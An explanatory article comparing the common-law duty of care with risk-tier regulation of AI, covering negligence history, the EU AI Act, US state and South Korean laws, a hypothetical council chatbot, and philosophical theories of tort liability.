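# Duty of care and risk tiers in AI regulation

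## What are a duty of care and a risk tier?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming certain other people. A driver owes one to other people on the road, a doctor to her patients, and a manufacturer to those who use its goods. The concept belongs mainly to the law of negligence, which judges in England, the United States and other common-law countries developed case by case. Negligence is the civil wrong of causing damage by breaching a duty of care. A risk tier is a category in a regulatory scheme. A legislature or agency sorts products into tiers by how dangerous it judges them to be, and sets in advance what the firms responsible for products in each tier must do. Lawmakers can use either approach to hold AI companies to account, and the European Union built its AI Act largely around tiers.

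### The elements of negligence

A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than the standard of care required, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

The count is partly a matter of taste. Courts have used anything from two elements to five, according to the UBC Wiki, a reference site at the University of British Columbia, and those who prefer five split causation in two. They ask whether the harm would have happened without the breach, and then, separately, whether it was too remote a consequence to charge to the defendant. However one counts, the claimant needs the full set. A firm that tests its product carelessly and harms nobody has not committed negligence, and nor has a firm that took every reasonable precaution and harmed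 somebody anyway. (Strict liability is different: there the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.)

*The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, from Lewis & Clark Law School, treats the existence of a duty as a yes-or-no question for the judge. If the answer is yes, the next question is how much care was due. The default is the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take in the same circumstances. People often confuse duty with breach, because "duty of care" sounds like something a company could owe more or less of.

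In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by Britain's Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how English law deals with accidental harm from AI. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the Taskforce's view that a radiologist owes her patient the same duty of care whether she reads a scan by eye or with an AI tool. But the tool affects the standard of care, which is the conduct needed to satisfy that duty and can change with technology. She may fall short by relying on a system she never checked or, in some circumstances, by not using one that would have found the patient's cancer.

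The separation matters in practice because a claim without a duty fails at once. It then makes no difference how careless the defendant was.

### How the duty came free of contract

For much of the nineteenth century, people hurt by goods they had not bought themselves usually lost in court. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), an English case, a mail coach gave way and threw its driver from his seat. The man who had undertaken to keep the coach safe had contracted with the Postmaster-General, not with the driver, so the driver lost. One judge feared that if the courts went one step beyond the parties to the contract, they would have no reason not to go fifty. Lawyers call this limit privity. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) recounts how it also took hold in New York and barred negligence claims against distant sellers and makers, though New York's judges made an exception for things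 like mislabelled poison.

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, the exception became broad enough to displace the rule. Buick sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. One wheel was made of bad wood, and when its spokes crumbled, the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick argued that it owed care only to its own buyer, the dealer. Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court, observed that the dealer was almost the only person who could be counted on not to drive the car. He held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care even without a contract, and wrote of that duty, "We have put its source in the law." The duty applies if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when carelessly made, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

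Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier, which, according to the dissenting judge, had already delivered eighty thousand wheels without one turning out to be made of defective wood. Cardozo still held Buick responsible for the finished product and said it should have put the parts through ordinary and simple tests. He expressly left open whether the wheel-maker also owed MacPherson a duty, remarking that the carelessness of a firm further back in the chain might be too remote from the person it hurt. AI products are often built in a similar way, with one firm's model inside another firm's product.

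British law made the same change sixteen years later, in a case about a bottle of ginger beer. Mrs Donoghue's friend bought it for her in a café in Paisley, and after she had drunk some of it, by her account, the remains of a decomposed snail floated out of the opaque bottle. She fell ill and claimed £500 from the manufacturer, David Stevenson, with whom she had no contract. A Scottish appeal court dismissed the claim before any evidence was heard. The House of Lords reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). The judges assumed her story was true and decided only whether a manufacturer would then owe the drinker a duty. They did not decide whether Stevenson had been careless, which is a question of breach.

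Lord Atkin, in the majority, said that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, whom he defined as "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind when I act. He took the language from the commandment to love one's neighbour but deliberately narrowed it, because a court cannot give a remedy to everyone who has been morally wronged. The ruling was narrower still, covering only products that leave the factory in the form in which the consumer will receive them, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine them on the way.

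Lord Buckmaster raised a serious objection in his dissent. If the maker of ginger beer owed this duty, he saw no reason why the maker of every other article, or the builder of a house, would not owe it too. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked, repeating a worry from the coach case. Lord Macmillan, in the majority, wrote that "the categories of negligence are never closed." He more or less accepted Buckmaster's premise, but it did not trouble him.

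The duty of care still runs from a particular defendant to particular people, or to a class of people whom the defendant could foresee. MacPherson and Mrs Donoghue won a place in that class for people who had no contract with the defendant. *The Myths of MacPherson*, Goldberg and Zipursky's article for the centenary of MacPherson's case, lists as a myth the reading that everyone has owed care to the whole world since 1916.

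### Three things that go by the same name

The duty in those two cases is the court-made one. The injured person enforces it by suing, and the usual remedy is money.

A statutory duty of care comes from legislation. The legislature decides who owes the duty and broadly what it is for, and a regulator often enforces it through investigations, orders and fines. One example is Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, under which the regulator Ofcom supervises online platforms. A regulator may be able to act before anyone has proved an injury, but an injured person may have no right to sue for a breach of the statute, even though the term "duty of care" can lead people to assume they do.

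Politicians also use "duty of care" as a slogan, which has no legal effect on its own. A minister who says AI companies have a duty of care to children might mean that a court would already award damages, that Parliament should pass an act, or only that the companies ought to behave better.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the meaning of "duty of care" varies between jurisdictions. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, abandoned in early 2025, defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law". A common lawyer would call that the standard of care. The European definition therefore combines the question of whether someone owes a duty with the question of how much care they must take.

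### What a tier does instead

Under risk-tier regulation, a legislature or regulator defines classes of AI system or model and sets obligations for the firms responsible for them. Firms may have to run tests, keep records, or tell users that they are talking to a machine. In the top class, they must keep the system off the market. The class may depend on what the system is for, such as screening job applicants, or on a property of the underlying model, such as how much computation went into training it. Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act uses both. A firm must meet the obligations of its class whether or not its system ever hurts anyone.

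A duty of care is owed to people, and courts decide case by case what it requires, whereas a risk tier applies to a system and has requirements that rule-makers set in advance.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) emphasizes the breadth of the court-made duty of care. The duty applies by default to nearly any risky activity, so nobody has to foresee a technology and list it in legislation, and a court can examine the facts of each case once harm has occurred. The drawback is that a firm may not learn exactly how much care was enough until somebody has been injured and a judge or jury has ruled. A firm under a risk tier can read its obligations in advance, but these include only what somebody thought to write down, and AI changes faster than most legislatures update the law.

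In practice, the two overlap. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that American courts often treat a firm's violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if it harms someone the statute was meant to protect. A list written for a tier can therefore influence the standard of care in a lawsuit.

### The council chatbot

Suppose a city council offers its residents an advice chatbot on its website. It bought the chatbot from a software company (the integrator), which had built it on a general AI model trained by a much larger company (the developer). The council is the deployer because it offers the chatbot to the public.

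Two residents use the chatbot in the same week. One, who has diabetes, mentions her blood sugar during a conversation about something else, and the chatbot tells her to halve her insulin. She does, and becomes seriously ill. The other asks about help with his rent, and the chatbot wrongly tells him that he has no claim to housing support. He believes the answer, does not apply, and goes without the money.

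Suppose both sue for negligence. Each has to find a defendant who owed them a duty, and none of the three candidates wrote the chatbot's words. Each has to show that the defendant was careless, perhaps by failing to test how the chatbot handled medical questions or by letting its housing information go out of date. Causation could also be hard to prove, because the woman might have cut her dose anyway after something a friend told her, and the man might never have got round to applying.

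The two have suffered different kinds of damage, which may decide the outcome. The woman has a bodily injury, which the general duty of care exists to prevent. The man has suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to his body or property, and English courts are much slower to compensate it. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, he would need a special relationship with the defendant, in which the defendant had assumed a responsibility towards him. A chatbot answering under the council's own name might conceivably create such a relationship.

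According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce left the use of AI by public authorities out of its statement, so its conclusions do not settle the position of the council, which is a public body. But public bodies have no general immunity. The UK Supreme Court held in a 2018 case about the police that public authorities are liable for causing personal injury under the ordinary law of negligence, which helps the woman more than the man.

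A regulator working with tiers would have classified the chatbot by its purpose before either resident logged on. The EU AI Act treats some systems used in access to essential services as high-risk, so the housing answers are the part of the chatbot more likely to attract heavy obligations, depending on how the law words the category and what the council uses the chatbot to do. The insulin answer is the easier case in negligence, but it may be the harder one under tiers. Nobody meant the chatbot to give medical advice, so its class may not have been designed to cover that answer, unless the rules also reach misuse that a firm could have predicted.

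## How does risk-tier regulation of AI work?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed example of risk-tier regulation. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Firms determine their system's tier by checking whether it falls into one of the categories the Act lists, rather than by calculating a risk score.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, depicts the tiers as a pyramid. Banned practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems and then systems with transparency duties. All other systems are at the base and largely free of obligations. General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, have separate rules.

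### Banned practices

The original Act banned eight practices. They include scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. Another is police use of live facial recognition in public, which the Act still allows under certain conditions for purposes such as finding a missing person. A large firm that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

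The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to add two bans, which took effect on 2 December. Firms may not market AI systems for producing realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or for producing child sexual abuse material. They also may not market a general image generator from which users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This test resembles the question of breach in negligence, because the product's legality depends on how much care the firm took.

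### Two routes into the high-risk class

High-risk systems are legal but subject to most of the Act's obligations. Most of these obligations fall on the provider, the Act's term for the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider of the council's chatbot would normally be the integrator.

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This route covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Lifts and many medical devices are examples. The July amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that stops a lift's doors closing on someone would still be a safety component, while software that shortens the wait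 for the lift probably would not.

The other route depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through each area in turn. To be high-risk by this route, a system must match a specific use on the list, such as selecting job applicants. Use by a school or a police force is not enough by itself. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

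Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends, judged by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Leaving the final decision to a human does not change that purpose. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider also cannot avoid the high-risk tier by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation of the system promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

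Article 6(3) offers a way out for systems on the Annex III list. The provider has to show that its system does at least one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for a later assessment.

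Such a system is exempt because it is thought not to materially influence the decision. In the Commission's examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that labels an applicant's documents "useful" or "less useful" cannot. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, finances or reliability.

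Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, a requirement that the July amendments simplified but kept. Nobody then checks separately whether the system is dangerous. A system that meets one of the conditions and does no profiling is exempt, even if some risk remains.

### What a high-risk provider must do

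Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from misuse it could reasonably foresee;
- use suitable training and test data, and examine the data for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations;
- design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene;
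- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality-management system;
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark;
- register the system, if it is on the Annex III list (with a few exceptions);
- monitor the system in use, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and report serious incidents.

Providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Outside bodies mainly assess regulated products and some biometric systems.

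Technical standards are supposed to spell out what words like "appropriate" require. A firm that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Risk tiers are supposed to let firms know their obligations in advance, but much of the detail they would need for high-risk AI does not exist yet.

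### Transparency duties and general-purpose models

Transparency duties apply to particular functions, regardless of the system's risk class. A provider must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.

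General-purpose models get their own classes because nobody can predict what people will use them for. Their developers must document the models, give information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A stricter class covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Developers in this class must also test their models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

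### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start in August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union postponed both in the July amendments, citing the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. These are the main dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
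| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of output by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

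A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance.

### California, New York and South Korea

California and New York base their tiers on the developer rather than on how the AI is used. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow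 a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds are similar to California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

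Computing power and revenue are easy to measure, and a developer knows both before it releases a model, but they are rough guides to danger. As training methods improve, a model below the computing threshold can be as capable as an older one above it. A revenue threshold also exempts a small company from the heavier duties even if its model is as dangerous as a large company's.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Its "high-impact" class covers AI that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including healthcare, energy, hiring, lending and eligibility for public services. Firms offering such AI must have plans to manage risk and protect users, provide human supervision and, as far as is technically possible, explain the system's results. A firm that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the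 science ministry, whereas an EU provider must decide for itself. The Korean act bans no practices outright. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### How well classification works

European firms classify their own AI systems, so the tiers depend on firms being able to tell which tier a system belongs in. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) points out that there is little evidence on whether they can.

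appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) is an early attempt to find out. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library of examples covering ten business functions. For each it asked whether the system counted as AI under the draft Act, whether the Act applied to it, whether it was prohibited and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

| Class | Systems | Share |
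|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

In 2021, the Commission estimated that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. appliedAI's figure could be from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The results varied widely by function. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, and seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

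I would not put much weight on the gap between 15% and 18%.

 appliedAI's examples were illustrations and not a sample of the market, and companies that the Act would burden helped to devise the method. The study also used drafts of the Act from 2021 and 2022. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the classifications, carries a warning that they do not take account of the Article 6(3) exemption. The exemption would presumably move some systems out of the high-risk class.

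The 40% is more troubling, since these were ordinary business tools and the people classifying them had studied the rules. One reason may be that classification can require both technical and legal expertise, and a small firm may have neither. In the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), only the computer scientists recognised some systems as high-risk, and only the legal scholar recognised others.

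Some of the doubts now have answers. appliedAI could not tell whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" the police. The European Commission says in its draft that such a company acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk on that ground. The new definition of "safety component" addresses another of appliedAI's complaints. No comparable study has yet tested whether firms classify AI systems more consistently as a result.

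### Classifying the council's chatbot

Suppose the council from the earlier example is in an EU country. Its chatbot is clearly an AI system, and giving advice to residents is not a banned practice. The product route does not apply either, provided the integrator never intended the chatbot for medical use. The insulin answer does not change this, because the Act treats foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. If the integrator had advertised the chatbot as a source of dosing advice, it might well count as a medical device, and the product route could then apply.

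That leaves Annex III, which covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant or refuse those benefits. The council is a public authority, and the Commission's draft lists housing benefits as essential. It is less clear whether the chatbot evaluates eligibility. It does not if it only explains the general rules, but it told a particular man that he had no claim. That sounds very much like an evaluation, even though no official took a decision about him.

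The European Commission's examples leave it unclear whether a council chatbot for residents is high-risk. A chatbot that gives a council official legal answers tailored to an applicant's case is high-risk because it influences the official's decision. But *Essential Services*, a Commission web page of examples, puts a comparable tool for bank customers outside the high-risk class. That tool helps people fill in a credit application and tells them how their answers may affect their chances, without taking part in the formal assessment. By analogy, a council chatbot for residents would not be high-risk either. It would be odd to regulate the official's chatbot more strictly, since an official is better placed than a resident to notice a wrong answer.

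If the chatbot falls within Annex III, Article 6(3) is unlikely to exempt it from the high-risk rules. Judging one man's claim is more than a preparatory task, and using his personal and financial details to do so probably amounts to profiling. The integrator would then have to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse, which could include residents asking about their medication. So the woman's protection under the high-risk rules may depend on how the law classifies the chatbot's answers about housing.

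In any case, the integrator must already ensure that residents know they are talking to a machine. The high-risk duties would not apply until August 2030 if the chatbot went on the market in 2026 and its design did not change significantly.

### Kaminski's critique

*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) argues that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice, and that this choice brings "policy baggage" from fields such as environmental and product-safety law. Regulators who think in terms of risk tend to assume that people will use the technology and that a regulator's job is to fix it. They handle harms they can quantify better than those they can't, such as a loss of dignity. They can also present a political decision, such as how much discrimination to tolerate, as a technical one.

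Her other complaint is that risk regulation typically does not compensate the people who get hurt. It also lacks the feedback of tort law, in which each lawsuit can reveal a danger nobody had planned for. Attempts to make risk regulation more responsive are open to capture by the industry.

SB 53 illustrates the preference for countable harms. It defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Harm from a chatbot that gave bad insulin advice to one person at a time might never meet that definition.

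The EU Act fits Kaminski's description less well, and she was writing about a draft of it. Its supporters can point out that it bans some uses, and that Annex III exists partly to protect fundamental rights, without requiring anyone to put a monetary value on them. There is also some feedback. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and lawmakers added the ban on non-consensual intimate images after "nudification" apps spread. Kaminski accepts that risk regulation can reduce some kinds of harm, and she distinguishes several versions of it, including one built around democratic oversight, so a risk-based law need not have all the problems she identifies.

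Supporters reply that compensation is a matter for other laws, which the Act leaves in place. The final text also lets anyone complain to a regulator, and gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system to make certain decisions about them. These rights would do little for the man who missed out on housing support. The council made no decision that it could explain to him, and although a complaint might lead to a fine, he would not receive the money.

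## Why might those who build or use AI owe duties to the people it affects?

The man who missed out on housing support could complain to a regulator, but he would only be reporting a broken rule, as a bystander might. To claim that he is owed the money, he has to show that the council or one of the companies had a duty to him. Philosophers call this a directed duty. A company's duty to put a CE mark on its product is undirected, because the company owes it to nobody in particular.

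Anyone can criticise a company for neglecting either sort of duty, but only the person to whom it owed a directed duty can claim to have been wronged, waive the duty, forgive the breach or demand a remedy. *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies* (Ripstein, 2011) compares "wrong" to "uncle". A company commits a private wrong only in relation to somebody whose rights it violates, just as a man is an uncle only in relation to a niece or nephew.

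Cardozo, the judge in the Buick case, applied this idea to carelessness in 1928. Railway guards in New York pushed a man aboard a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. The guards may have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to her, so she lost her case.

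Legal philosophers disagree about why anyone owes strangers a duty of this kind, and on the economic view the idea is barely needed.

### Calabresi and the cost of accidents

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor and later a judge, pointed out in 1965 that societies choose to have accidents. A speed limit of 5 mph would save many lives, but people would not accept the delays. If some accidents are worth tolerating, he reasoned, the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

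The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains the economic argument for liability. If bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the efficient amount of safety. But an AI developer can't negotiate with everyone its model might hurt, so the law has to provide the incentives that a bargain would have. Calabresi favoured strict liability, under which a company pays for every injury it causes. The company will then buy precautions until the next one costs more than the injuries it would prevent, and it has a reason to invent cheaper ones. Richard Posner, another founder of the field, preferred negligence, under which a company pays only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm.

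This is a reason for the developer to pay somebody, but not obviously to pay the woman who halved her insulin, since a fine would serve the same purpose. Weinrib (1989), in *The Special Morality of Tort Law*, observes that if deterrence were the point, nobody would need to be hurt before a company paid, and the payment would not need to depend on the size of the injury.

Posner argues that damages give the plaintiff a reason to sue, which makes her a kind of private enforcer of the law. In *Private Wrongs*, a review of a book by Ripstein, Kornhauser (2016) adds that American antitrust law lets customers sue over anti-competitive practices, although its purpose is economic. So a law that lets one person sue another is not necessarily about what they owe each other.

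That explains why a state might allow the woman to sue, but it doesn't show that the developer owed her anything. If a regulator could reduce injuries more cheaply, the same argument would favour regulation instead. The argument also seems to apply equally to a company that had no part in causing an accident but could have cheaply prevented it, yet negligence law imposes no general duty to rescue. Calabresi did not think efficiency was the only consideration, and held that unjust ways of cutting costs should be rejected.

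### Corrective justice

Weinrib's own account starts from the relationship between the person who does a harm and the person who suffers it. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who called it corrective justice, and from Kant. The argument has five steps:

1. A harm done and suffered is a single transaction, and only what belongs to that transaction counts. A company can't excuse itself by showing that it is usually careful.
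2. A reason for liability must apply to both parties at once. Deterrence is a reason to penalise the doer whoever gets the money, and compensation is a reason to help the sufferer whoever pays.
3. The parties are equals, so neither can set the terms alone. This is why courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and do not settle for the defendant's best efforts.
4. Someone who carelessly injures another person wrongs her. His duty existed when he acted, and the damages he pays are not a fee for permission to hurt people.
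5. A court should therefore work out what this defendant owed this claimant, and leave the general welfare to legislators.

Weinrib (2001), in *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, calls the link between the parties "correlativity" and reports that two prominent theorists, Jules Coleman and Stephen Perry, came to accept it after first rejecting it.

The five steps give little guidance on which harms are wrongs. Ripstein argues that each person is entitled to decide how to use her own body, mental capacities and property, which he calls her "means". Other people may not use these means without her permission, or damage them by acting in ways that characteristically cause such damage. They have no general duty to help her, and they do not wrong her by destroying something she relied on but did not own.

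On this view, the woman with diabetes has a straightforward complaint if someone's carelessness led to the insulin answer. The theory also explains why courts are reluctant to compensate losses like the man's, since nobody damaged anything that was already his. However, Ripstein leaves room for claims about careless statements.

Kornhauser thinks the argument risks being circular, because tort law helps determine how far a property right extends, so that right can't by itself justify tort law. He also complains that Ripstein's book ignores product liability, which courts developed over about half a century, apparently in response to mass production. That omission is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the theory to AI. Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* that tort lawyers who care about justice should think more about how to share the burdens and benefits of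 risky activities fairly.

Ripstein accepts that abstract principles only frame a dispute and that legal institutions have to fill in much of the content. His allies reply to Keating that courts lose the distinction between injuring someone and failing to help her once they start balancing everyone's interests. Both points seem right, but they leave open whether an AI company has a duty not to damage, for example, a person's emotional independence.

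### Civil recourse

Goldberg and Zipursky, who criticize the myths about MacPherson's case, agree with Weinrib that a tort is a wrong to a particular person, but they disagree with him about the remedy. Their argument draws on John Locke's idea of a social contract. The state forbids people to take revenge or help themselves to compensation, so it owes them another way to respond to a wrong, and it meets this duty by letting them sue. On this view, a careless company has no duty to pay damages until the victim sues and wins, but the victim has the power to make it answer for the wrong. This fits cases in which money can't repair the loss, such as the death of a child.

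Posner and Calabresi object that the principle is empty, because it amounts only to the observation that victims start lawsuits. Ripstein objects to the part about revenge. People are furious with a bystander who callously watches someone drown, yet he has committed no tort, so the law can't just be an outlet for anger.

New Zealand presents a different problem because it has replaced negligence claims for personal injury with public insurance. If states owe victims a way to sue, New Zealand is violating the rights of its injured citizens, which few people believe. If they don't, the right to recourse seems to exist only where a state has chosen to grant it.

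Goldberg and Zipursky could reply that a state may offer a good enough substitute for lawsuits. But an insurance fund pays people without making anyone answer to them, which was supposed to be the point of suing. Still, they have identified something victims would lose if AI law consisted only of risk tiers. The woman could then report her injury, but an official would decide whether to act on it.

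### Fletcher on one-sided risks

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, starts from a principle modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice, that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Two pilots flying near each other impose roughly equal risks, so neither takes more than a fair share of security. A pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to him. If he crashes into a house, he should pay the owner, however useful flying may be. He may keep flying, because the compensation makes up for the security the homeowner lost.

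Fletcher's theory explains why the same activity can lead to liability in one place and not in another. In an English case, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbouring coal mine, and the mill owner had to pay. Fletcher thinks the mill owner would not have had to pay in textile country, where everyone had reservoirs.

Fletcher's argument seems to fit AI well, because a developer exposes people to risks from its model and almost none of them can impose similar risks on the developer. But Fletcher excuses defendants who could not have known of a risk, and developers often discover what a model can do only after they release it. Weinrib asks why sympathy for the defendant should deprive the victim of compensation.

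In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Hurd (2003) admires Fletcher's article but disagrees with its thesis that the injustice lies in imposing an unequal risk. If it did, the injustice would be complete before anyone got hurt, and people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". She also doubts that anyone can compare the risks. If one neighbour keeps an ocelot that might pounce from a tree and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement, both create "risks from above", but so does a golfer, and a judge has no principle for deciding how broadly to draw the category.

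Fletcher partly answers the charge about harm. He describes the right as one not to suffer injury from an extra risk without compensation, so injury is part of the complaint. Hurd would say he added this only to make the theory fit the law. The problem of comparing risks is less serious for AI, since a resident asking about her rent poses no real danger to a developer, however risks are classified.

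Slavny (2024) argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that two considerations override reciprocity: who could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The first usually counts against AI companies, which can test a system in ways its users can't. The second is less clear because users benefit too, though a job applicant rejected by a faulty system may get nothing from it.

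### Duties that come from a relationship

Each of these arguments can apply to strangers. But many people tell a chatbot about their health or marriage and take its advice, and some scholars think this creates a separate duty.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued since the mid-2010s that some online companies are "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone who must act loyally for another person, as a doctor or lawyer must. Clients have to reveal sensitive information to these professionals and can't easily check their work, so the law requires care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argues that online companies are in a similar position because they invite trust and learn far more about their users than their users learn about them. He concludes that they should have similar, though weaker, duties not to use that information against their users. Balkin later applied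 the idea to companies that use algorithms and AI. He recognised that it does not protect people who never use a service, and proposed a separate duty to the public, modelled on the law of nuisance, not to push the harms of automated decisions onto others.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, two American legal scholars, replied in 2019 that a social media company funded by advertising profits when people stay online longer and reveal more, whereas a doctor does not make most of her money by selling access to her patients. They doubted that the company's directors, who also have duties to shareholders, could be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also worried that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from the companies' market power and business models. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law while they pursue profits, so a legal duty to users would come first, and that governments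 could also enforce competition law.

Balkin's answer deals with the legal conflict but not the commercial one. A court would have to decide which ordinary business decisions are disloyal, and if it found very few, the duty would change little. An AI company that earns its money from subscriptions may have less reason to exploit its users' data, but it still wants them to come back.

The comparison with professionals is closer when software acts on someone's behalf. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) compare AI agents that make choices under uncertainty to financial advisers and lawyers. A developer who determines how much risk an agent will take with a user's savings has made part of the user's decision for him.

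Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would place the duty on individual engineers. She argues that companies chase profit, governments lack the expertise to keep up and lawsuits against technology firms mostly fail, whereas engineers make the decisions that cause or prevent harm. She would require them to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical and ethical standards, and engineers who fell short could lose their livelihood. She cites the hundreds of AI tools that appeared in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, some built, tested and deployed within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors and concluded that none was ready for patients, but hospitals were already using them.

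One difficulty is that, unlike a doctor treating a patient, an engineer may write one part of a model that hundreds of colleagues work on, and her employer decides when to release it. Sharma's plan is meant to give her more power against her employer, because the company couldn't lawfully replace her with someone unlicensed if she refused to approve a dangerous product. The plan might well prevent careless work, but it doesn't explain why the engineer or the company would owe a duty to someone the product injures.

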